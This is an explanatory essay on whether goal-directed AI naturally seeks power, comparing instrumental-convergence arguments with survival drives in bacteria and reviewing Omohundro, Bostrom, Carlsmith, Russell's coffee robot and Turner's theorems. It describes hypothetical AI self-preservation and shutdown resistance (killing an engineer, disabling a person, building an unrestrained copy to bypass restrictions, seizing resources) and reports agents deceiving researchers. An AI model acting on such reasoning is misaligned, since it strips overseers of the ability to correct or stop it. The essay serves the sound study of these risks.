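# Whether Goal-Directed AI Naturally Seeks Power, and How This Differs from a Bacterium's Drive to Survive

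## What it means to ask whether power-seeking is natural

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and power-seeking means acting to gain or keep it. Researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems would seek power without anyone intending it. Much of the disagreement involves a comparison with living things, which act to keep themselves going. A bacterium swims towards food by a fixed routine built by natural selection (the spread of heritable variants that leave more copies than their rivals). The bacterium doesn't have to work out why food is worth having. If an AI system sent to fetch coffee could predict the results of its actions, it could work out that money would pay for the coffee, that a door pass would get it into the building, and that it should stay switched on until it gets back. It could do this without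 natural selection having shaped it.

The question matters because a machine that sought power would be harder to stop than one that merely broke. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such a machine with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not try to spread. A power-seeking system would try, possibly with more skill than the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this, since their structure suits them to copying themselves, but he holds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

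### Goals, plans and drives

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour an observer can best predict from the outcome it tends to bring about across varying circumstances. A household thermostat is a humble example: open a window or light the fire, and the room drifts back to 20 degrees. The definition asks nothing about what goes on inside the system, which makes it generous. Carlsmith notes that even a forest fire meets many proposed definitions of agency, because it tends to end in the same way from many starting points. (For a fire, though, fuel and wind predict at least as well as any supposed aim.)

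A planner is a goal-directed system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Carlsmith's main example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who uses her understanding of how the world works to choose steps that will get her there. Because she predicts, she can find means she has never been rewarded for using, such as an airline she has never flown with. A thermostat makes no predictions, so it can't discover new ways to keep a room warm, such as double glazing. Carlsmith does not require a planner to have feelings or a goal written down inside it. It only has to do something close enough to planning that we can predict its behavior correctly by treating it as a planner.

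Planning and reflex are sometimes hard to tell apart. Pulling a hand off a hot stove looks like a simple "if this, then that" response in the nervous system, and Carlsmith grants that much of human life may be more like this than like planning a trip. But complicated thought is also built from simple steps, so a system made of simple steps may still be able to plan.

Planning alone also does not enable a system to consider gaining power. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a planner on Carlsmith's definition because it looks ahead to the results of its moves. But its model of the world covers only the game, so it cannot represent an off switch or a bank account, or include either in a plan. The argument about power-seeking concerns planners whose models are broad enough to cover what would happen if they had more computing power, or if people tried to turn them off.

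A system's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The final goal determines how much time and effort an instrumental goal is worth. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe a mathematician whose final goal is to spend her time proving important theorems. Money is an instrumental goal for her because it keeps her fed and housed. They write that she would cross the street for an extra $10 million but may well refuse to give up a large part of her life to getting rich.

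Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, and that many capable agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists several such goals, including self-preservation. Much of the later debate has been about whether the usefulness of these goals makes capable agents likely to pursue them.

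A survival drive, by contrast, is a built-in tendency to act in ways that keep an organism or its lineage going, whether or not the organism has any representation of survival. For example, a person pulls their hand off a hot stove before thinking about burns. The definition includes lineage because the individual does not always benefit. A honeybee that stings an intruder at the hive may die as a result, while the colony, which shares its genes, survives.

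*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) caused some confusion by using "drive" for any tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom preferred to avoid the term, which suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. Hardly anyone feels a drive to file a tax return, but filing one averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants. The coffee-fetching machine has a similar reason to stay switched on, whereas the bacterium's swimming is more like pulling a hand off a hot stove.

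### Power over outcomes and power over people

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are, which need not involve control over people. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of possibilities. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a similar idea, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with so many goals, while a person in physical restraints has little power because they can achieve few. Survival also preserves power because, as Tarsney points out, an agent that no longer exists can do nothing further. Even a machine that recharges its battery before an errand is gaining power in this general sense, though there is nothing worrying about it.

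Worries about AI concern a narrower kind of power, which Levinstein and Rushing call resource control. It is the ability to allocate or withhold what matters to humanity, including the ability to direct what other people do. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. By contrast, control of one of Jupiter's moons might be crucial to some unusual goal without giving anyone this kind of power.

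"Power" can mean being well placed to reach a goal or controlling resources, and these differ more often than the word suggests. Levinstein and Rushing think an AI system with a distant goal will predictably try to put itself in a position to succeed whatever happens. They compare two travellers taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveller has more power, but not over anyone else. Chess players similarly take control of the centre before they know how they will give mate. But being president, an extreme form of resource control, would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. They note that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid the presidency.

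On this account, whether a system that seeks a good position will also seek control over people depends on its goal and on what it can already do. It might if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. Levinstein and Rushing put the chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%, and describe the figure as a personal estimate. The figure matters little by itself, but the step from seeking resources to seeking control matters a lot, because showing that planners will want money, spare parts or a charged battery does not show that they will want to rule anyone.

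Their examples also show why it is hard to predict what a system will seek without knowing its goal. Money helps with many goals but not much with becoming a Catholic monk. The system will look for what helps with its own goal, but an observer who doesn't know that goal can only ask what would help with most goals. The observer's guess therefore gets worse as the system's goal becomes less typical.

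It also matters whether a system wants power as a means or for its own sake. Bostrom makes this distinction about survival: people seem to value their own survival partly for its own sake, while an AI system might not, but could still have reason to stay in existence so that it can keep working towards its goal. A system that wants survival or power only as a means should stop wanting it when it is no longer useful, whereas a system that wants it for its own sake would have no such reason to stop. For example, Bostrom observes that software able to make exact copies of itself might have little reason to protect any particular copy. Carlsmith concentrates on power as a means but allows that a system could come to value power directly, for instance if having power went along with good performance during training.

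Holding power also differs from seeking it. If people give a system control of a power grid or an investment fund, the system has not sought power, though it might do so later by resisting attempts to take that control back.

### Three readings of "natural"

Calling power-seeking natural for AI can mean that it follows from the logic of having goals, whatever the system's history. Almost any final goal gives a planner a reason to gain and keep power, just as wanting to reach an island gives anyone a reason to find a boat. Turner and colleagues take this view, tracing the tendency in the idealised agents they study to the structure of the environment rather than to human-like instincts. Argument and proof are the right tools for testing such a claim, but they can establish only what an agent of a given description has reason to do.

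Calling power-seeking natural can also mean that it results from the process that made the system. For bacteria and people that process is natural selection, and for today's AI models it is training, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Power-seeking can be natural in this sense even if the system never reasons its way to it. Alexander Turner's *Intrinsic power-seeking* sketches how this might happen: many tasks involve gaining power, training repeatedly reinforces the actions that complete those tasks, and there is a decent chance that this strengthens a tendency to gain power for the AI's own sake. If that is right, training could make a model seek power without any further goal, much as natural selection gave people a taste for sugar.

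"Natural" can also describe what appears in real systems unless somebody removes it. Omohundro's definition of a drive suggests this default reading, and only observation of real systems can finally settle whether power-seeking is natural in this sense. Tarsney, however, uses "default tendency" to mean one found among agents with most *possible* final goals. Companies try to train in some goals and train out others, rather than drawing them at random from all possible goals. Tarsney therefore treats the difficulty of removing an unwanted tendency as a further premise, and says it is unclear whether removing one reliably will be hard.

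People who accept one of these readings often reject another. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told a conference in 2023 that humans have inherent motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and that AI has none. So the origin reading fails for AI, at least where the origin in question is evolution. Yet Hinton also expected that a system able to set its own subgoals would quickly realise that getting more control is a very good subgoal, which is the logical reading.

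Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* accepts that blind selection, if applied to machines, would produce ones that resist being switched off, but denies that having a goal is enough. A chess engine about to deliver checkmate doesn't resist a reboot, even though it can't win if it is unplugged. The essay attributes this to the engine's goal, which extends no further than the game. That may be so, but a chess engine, like AlphaGo, models only the board, so it couldn't plan to prevent being unplugged whatever its goal was. The example shows that a goal without knowledge of the off switch produces no resistance, but it doesn't show what a planner with that knowledge would do.

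The logical reading can be true when the default reading is false. For example, a planner might have a reason to avoid being shut down, but its makers might have trained it to let people shut it down anyway. The reverse is also possible. A language model trained on human writing might behave self-protectively because people in that writing do, even if no plan lies behind the behaviour and the model never had to struggle to survive.

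### Four answers

Omohundro, Bostrom and Hinton hold that a sufficiently capable planner will tend to pursue survival, resources and control, even if nobody designed it to, because it will work out that they help it achieve whatever goal it has.

Others reply that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

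The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article, that drives need natural selection. In their view, intelligence supplies only the means to a goal, and the urge to dominate comes from a survival instinct that AI systems never had to acquire because they never had to evolve.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and argues that caring about survival depends on being alive, or at least on having a body that must maintain itself or fall apart. In Di Paolo's view, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) presents it, self-preservation cannot be merely a subgoal, because a system either has its own existence at stake in everything it does or does not care about surviving at all.

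## The case that any capable agent with a goal has reason to seek power

Omohundro (2009) makes the case with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. The robot's only goal is to win games. It can't win games once it is unplugged, so a robot intelligent enough to see this would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Omohundro thought this would be true whether the robot used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, as long as it chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

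Omohundro (2013) takes the example further in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot has reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and pay for tutors, and to hack computers, because more computing power would improve its play. If an engineer keeps trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill the engineer. This requires no ill will, because the robot's goal gives weight only to chess, so murder counts neither for nor against a plan.

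Omohundro's conclusion is about what happens by default. Designers could give the robot other goals that count against theft and murder, and he urges them to. He is much less hopeful about restraining the robot. If designers deny it access to its own code, an intelligent system that would benefit from changing the code will look for a way around the barrier. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a second machine without the aversion and have that machine do the work.

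### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom generalised the argument by first separating intelligence from goals. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi for ever. If it is true, we can infer almost nothing about a system's final goal from the fact that it is very intelligent. Bostrom argues that we can still predict some of its behaviour, because certain things would help with a wide range of final goals. He calls this instrumental convergence and lists five such things.

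Self-preservation comes first on the list. Whether a machine is calculating digits of pi or counting grains of sand, it will get further if it is still running next year. This reason applies only to goals that extend into the future, and it is weaker if the machine has copies. Omohundro thinks that even a system with many copies would usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. If the copies are exact, though, it should have little reason to doubt their commitment.

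An agent also has reason to keep its final goal from changing. If someone altered Omohundro's robot to value checkers as well as chess, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. Bostrom considers this reason more basic than survival for software that can easily change bodies. But an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. Omohundro adds that an agent facing destruction may accept a partial change of goals as the lesser loss. Similarly, a person who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

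Better reasoning and more knowledge help an agent choose well, whatever the options. Omohundro points out that an improvement to a system's own algorithms takes resources once but benefits the system from then on, which favours making such improvements early. But thinking also uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that can rely on expert advice may likewise have little need for expertise of its own.

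Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials and energy. A sand counter could use faster sensors, and a paperclip maker could use cheaper steel. But what counts as better depends on whose goals are considered. Bostrom notes that mechanical looms made weaving more efficient, but that handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reason to oppose them.

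The last item is resources. People often accumulate wealth for status. Bostrom argues that an AI system without rivals would still have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run on, because with advanced technology it could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. Even a system that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could use additional resources to repeatedly check that there really were 32. He adds that this continues only if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, so even a small fixed downside per check would eventually make the system stop.

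Bostrom's most dramatic prediction, that a superintelligence without rivals would colonise space, depends just as much on the resources expansion would require. He imagines a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so that a single launch could eventually bring in the resources of many galaxies. With so much to gain from one launch, almost any goal would justify it. Bostrom accepts that an agent without such technology, or one competing with equally strong agents, may often find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes.

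### Power as a larger set of options

As Tarsney observes, neither Omohundro nor Bostrom makes much explicit use of the concept of power, but most of the items on Bostrom's list are ways to have more of it. Carlsmith builds the argument around power directly, and holds that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Suppose an agent can choose any outcome in a set *A*, and then gains power that lets it choose from a larger set *B*, which contains everything in *A* and more. If *u* measures how good each outcome is by the agent's own standard, then

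max *u* over *B* ≥ max *u* over *A*.

The best outcome in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, whatever *u* is. This is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't establish how often the larger set contains something strictly better, which is the question Turner and colleagues address with theorems. It also leaves out any resources the agent must use or risks it must take to get from *A* to *B*.

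Carlsmith therefore presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what advanced planners will do. He can imagine exceptions, such as an AI system running an electricity grid that schemes to send all the electricity to one town, against its designers' wishes, but never considers a plan to gain more control. Training might produce such systems, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see. But Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance", since the system would have to understand that more control would help, plan skilfully in every other respect, and reliably pass over that one kind of plan.

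He also considers the objection that most people plan well without being especially power-hungry. He answers that getting power usually demands a lot of them, and that most would take it if it were as easy to get as the mathematician's $10 million across the street. People have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, they live under laws, and many think some ways of getting power are wrong. An AI system might differ in all these respects.

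Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as an early sign of the same logic in machines. Two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek, with hiders rewarded only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps in the game, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders barricaded their room with blocks, the seekers used a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning was involved, and that the researchers seem to have designed the game to see whether agents would learn to use tools. Still, the experiment shows that a simple reward can lead agents to compete for resources they aren't directly rewarded for controlling.

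In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith concludes that his earlier account of instrumental convergence was too vague. Showing that an AI system has *some* incentive to seek power isn't enough, because it may have stronger reasons not to. He compares it to an employee who is wondering whether to steal from her company by hacking the payment system. She will consider how likely she is to succeed, how much she would gain, what would happen if she failed, how she feels about the things she would have to do along the way, and how good her life is if she stays honest. Roughly, a planner seeks power when

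*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) − (cost of the path) > value of the best alternative,

where *p* is the probability of success. If a system could take over the world easily and by many different routes, *p* would be close to 1 and the cost of the path close to zero, so even a slight use for power would tip the balance. Carlsmith thinks that the classic arguments concentrated on this extreme case. For systems with less of an advantage over everyone else, he finds it much less clear that power-seeking would be worth it.

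### The coffee problem

The best-known illustration of the argument assumes none of these drawbacks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave it on Facebook in 2019, in reply to LeCun and Zador's claim that only evolution produces a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

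Suppose that the chance of the person switching the robot off is 0.1, and that a delivered coffee is worth 1. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 0.9. If it presses the button, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises expected reward will press the button. The same holds for any probability *p* above zero, since 1 is more than 1 − *p*. The robot has no survival instinct or dislike of the person, and pressing the button adds 0.1 to its expected reward only because it makes the delivery certain.

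Zador objected that a real robot would have to worry about people fighting back. That risk could change the robot's best choice. If pressing the button had a 0.2 chance of provoking someone else to stop the robot, its chance of success after pressing would fall to 0.8, and it would do better to leave the button alone. Russell replied that this changed the problem, as if someone denied that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell had shown that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without anyone building in a survival instinct. Zador was asking how often that reason would win in practice, which can't be worked out from a problem where pressing the button carries no risk.

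LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective, and compared this to building a car without brakes. In the coffee problem, a safeguard could be a penalty for interfering with the person. If the penalty is *c*, pressing the button earns 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever *c* is greater than 0.1, the risk of being switched off. If that risk rose to 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. Designers who don't know the risk can set the penalty above 1, the full value of the coffee, so that interfering isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

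So the size of the penalty is easy to get right, but it is hard to specify what the penalty should apply to. Zador had remarked that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. A robot penalised for disabling people but not for using forcefields would use one if it could, and would again expect a reward of 1. If the designers penalised forcefields too, the robot might take a route where nobody could reach it. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it in the machine. He compared the problem to what economists call externalities, which are harms, such as pollution, that a company's objective leaves out.

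LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as evidence. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier, once the bad effects became clear. Russell drew the opposite conclusion from the case, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, and concluded that people must be able to update it. He expected this to be easier with machines than with people, since engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

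That remedy works only if the machine allows the update, and a capable planner with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent it, as Bostrom described. Facebook could correct its software because the software wasn't planning to resist changes. LeCun could fairly say in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous, and that engineers had no good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. AI agents now do this routinely, so his argument has to rest on the safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the discussion, suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objective right, while Russell would not be when human survival was at stake.

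Russell's own proposal also shows that "any goal" is too strong, since some goals give a planner reason to let people stop it. Scientific American describes a robot that wants to satisfy human values but isn't sure what they are. If a person reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence that it is about to do something the person would object to, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. The coffee robot resists being switched off because it has a fixed goal and no doubt about it.

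### Hinton's version

Hinton agrees with LeCun that AI systems lack inborn motives such as hunger. They disagree about how strongly a system's behaviour would be influenced by subgoals it derives from the goals people give it. LeCun told Russell that such subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in drives do. As evidence, he said that orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social, don't try to dominate one another. Hinton expects these subgoals to be strong enough to matter. In 2023 he called control a very good subgoal and, Brown reports, noted that some versions of ChatGPT could already create their own subgoals.

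By August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton was naming survival as well as control as a subgoal. He told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI systems will quickly develop both, and that there was good reason to believe any AI able to act on its own would try to stay alive (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

In September 2026 Hinton gave an example that includes a system much cleverer than the chess robot. He imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, and that they probably did not mean for it to kill them.

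Hinton didn't find this very reassuring. He thinks present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they have been set, rather than to look after people. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes understanding what people want from pursuing it for its own sake. A system could know exactly what its designers wanted and use that knowledge only to predict when they would interfere. Hinton also expects that even a benevolent system, if it were far more intelligent than people, would often take control from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". That would be power over people, which goes much further than the chess robot's goal of staying plugged in. A system would have reason to seek such power only if people were so slow or obstructive that working around them worked better than cooperating with them.

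As evidence, Hinton pointed to a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had told AI agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and the agents coordinated with each other and deceived researchers about what they had done. Their behavior fits his prediction that AI systems will find means nobody asked for, but it fits equally well if the agents had learned such habits in training and hadn't worked out at the time that secrecy would help.

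### Whether capable systems pursue goals consistently

Each version of the argument assumes that a capable system picks a goal and sticks to it. Omohundro tries to derive this from a branch of economics. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome:

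EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*).

According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presents it, an agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility, or else it can lose resources for nothing in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would have to score higher than itself. If the traveller starts in Memphis and pays $100 for each move to a city she prefers, she will go to Chicago, then New York, then back to Memphis, and end up $300 poorer.

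Researchers call this a coherence argument. Omohundro adds that rivals in markets and in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they happen to find, whereas an AI system able to redesign itself could look for all of them and remove them. He therefore expects such systems to become increasingly like the ideal agents of economics. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. Omohundro also limits his claim to cases where the repairs don't take too many resources.

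A more damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour at all. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) attributes this objection to the AI researcher Rohin Shah and illustrates it with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. If the creature assigns a utility of 1 to making exactly the twitches it does make, in exactly those circumstances, and 0 to anything else, it perfectly maximises expected utility but has no use for money or allies. The traveller can be defended in the same way, since she may have wanted a round trip. So even if advanced AI systems do maximise expected utility, it doesn't follow that they are goal-directed in the sense that would make power useful to them.

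Grace accepts that a coherent twitcher is possible but doubts that we should expect one. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence also depends on what happens inside a system, which an observer may not see. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agree.

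She applies this to an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and still can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, then both the assistant and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and a more consistent competitor might replace it.

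Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed in most cases. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one odd sequence of trades. It would then want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them. She thinks AI systems will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and will get better at pursuing them.

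This argument bases a forecast on a theorem, and Grace acknowledges how uncertain the forecast is. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. The argument may not apply directly to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, with nothing inside it that resembles preferences.

The argument that agents have reason to seek power requires less consistency from them than Omohundro hoped to prove. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith requires only that a system care at least a little about some outcome in the world, carry out its plans instead of abandoning them, and look far enough ahead for power to be useful. The last condition alone excludes many ordinary jobs. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it probably wouldn't have time.

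## What has been proved about goals and power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence mostly from examples. Several researchers have since tried to prove parts of it. To do so, they had to define an agent, power, and what it means for "most" goals to favour power, and their results depend heavily on those definitions.

Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorems. Their theorems use the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system called the agent learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions the agent can take in each state, and a probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at each time step it spends there. A policy determines what the agent does in each state.

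Rewards count for less the later they come. The agent multiplies a reward that is *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 0.5 when it is one step away and 0.25 when it is two steps away. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient, because a reward far in the future counts almost as much as one now. An optimal policy earns the largest possible total of discounted rewards.

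### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues treat a reward function as a goal, and define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*R*, *s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, *V*(*R*, *s*) is the discounted total reward that the best policy for *R* earns from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from that distribution. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. An agent that collected a reward of 1 at every future step would earn γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ / (1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns that total back into 1, so power is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

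Suppose an agent must choose between a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and a hub. From the hub, it must move at the next step to one of nine end states, which are also permanent. We draw a reward for each state independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

In the shutdown state, the agent collects the same reward for ever. That reward averages 0.5, so the state's power is 0.5. From the hub, the agent can go to whichever of the nine end states has the highest reward. Nine random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into ten gaps of equal average length, so the highest point is on average 0.1 below 1, and the hub's power is 0.9. With *n* end states, the hub's power would be *n* / (*n* + 1). A second option therefore raises power from 0.5 to about 0.67, while a tenth option raises it only from 0.9 to about 0.91.

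A perfectly patient agent ignores the one step it spends at the hub and compares the ten permanent states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent prefers shutdown in one draw out of ten. A less patient agent gives more weight to the hub's own reward, which is no better on average than the reward for shutdown. It prefers shutdown with probability 0.5 − 0.4γ, or three draws in ten when γ is 0.5. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so the hub's extra options don't affect its choice and it is equally likely to choose the hub or shutdown.

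This agent knows its reward function from the start. When it goes to the hub, it does so because the state it wants most is on the other side, not to keep its options open in case it changes its mind. The nine-in-ten chance that the state is there reflects only the uncertainty of an observer who doesn't know the reward function.

### The two theorems

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If the only possible reward function gave 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown would have the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a convenient distribution, so they considered every way of reassigning a reward function's numbers among the states. Going to the hub is better for "most" reward functions if, whatever the numbers are, it is better than shutdown in at least as many assignments as it is worse. If the ten permanent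 states in the example have ten different numbers, shutdown gets the highest in a tenth of the assignments. For a patient agent, the hub is therefore better in nine assignments for every one in which shutdown is better.

According to the first theorem, states with more options have more power for most reward functions. One state has at least as many options as another if, after we swap the names of some pairs of states, the agent can do everything from the first state that it could do from the second. For example, an agent in a dead end can only stay there, while an agent in a second state can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. Staying in the second state is a copy of being stuck in the dead end, and moving is an additional option. With uniformly distributed rewards, the dead end has power 1/2 and the second state has power 2/3.

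Because power is an average, the proof by Turner and colleagues relabels whole probability distributions over reward functions. Take any distribution that gives the dead end more power than the richer state, and swap the names of the two states. The richer state now has a copy of whatever made the dead end attractive, so it has more power. Each distribution that favours the dead end is paired with a different one that favours the richer state, so within any set of relabelled distributions, at least as many favour the richer state. If its extra options include something that could be uniquely best for some reward function, there are also sets in which strictly more of them favour it.

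The second theorem is that actions that keep options open tend to be optimal. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the region down one path contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do down the other, and the agent can enter these regions only by taking one of the two paths from the fork. Then, for any discount rate, the path with more options is optimal under at least as many relabellings as the other path. If the agent also can't return to the fork from the smaller region, the path with more options tends to lead to more power. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it would permanently reduce what the robot could do.

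Neither theorem strictly covers the choice between shutdown and the hub. An agent can stay in the shutdown state but can't stay at the hub, so the hub's options don't include an exact copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues have further results for perfectly patient agents, and these results compare only the places where an agent can end up. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run tends not to end up in any particular permanent state if it could reach others. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

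Under this result, an agent may still pass through a state it is unlikely to want to end up in. A robot might drive through the middle of a room even though it is unlikely to want to stop there for ever. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so if it doesn't want to end up there, it must avoid entering it. The count depends, however, on representing shutdown as one state among many, which is one of the things Thorstad objects to.

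An action that leads to more power isn't always better. Turner and colleagues describe a very patient agent that can go to a place with access to three permanent states, or go more directly to a place with access to only two of them. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first place has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But in two draws out of three, the state with the highest reward is one of the two the agent can reach more directly, so going through the more powerful place would be a detour. The theorems exclude such cases because they require a fork at which the agent can't reach the same states by both paths.

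The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Under that assumption, you would oddly have the power to win the lottery, because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an environment has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, a new agent acting at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the three easy states, and would rise to 5/6 if it learned to reach all five, so an agent can gain power by learning, without moving to a different state.

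Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. In most real tasks, an agent can't see the whole state of the world, and even very good trained policies are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour, rather than drawing one at random. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

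### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

An earlier model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), includes resources directly. It divides the universe into regions. At each time step the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up or produce resources. The agent tries to maximize the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. The state of some region, such as the one where people live, may make no difference to that sum.

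Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that every optimal plan takes resources from that region if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have a way to extract resources from the region that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually produce the energy used to make them. Second, the extracted resources must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could have done without them.

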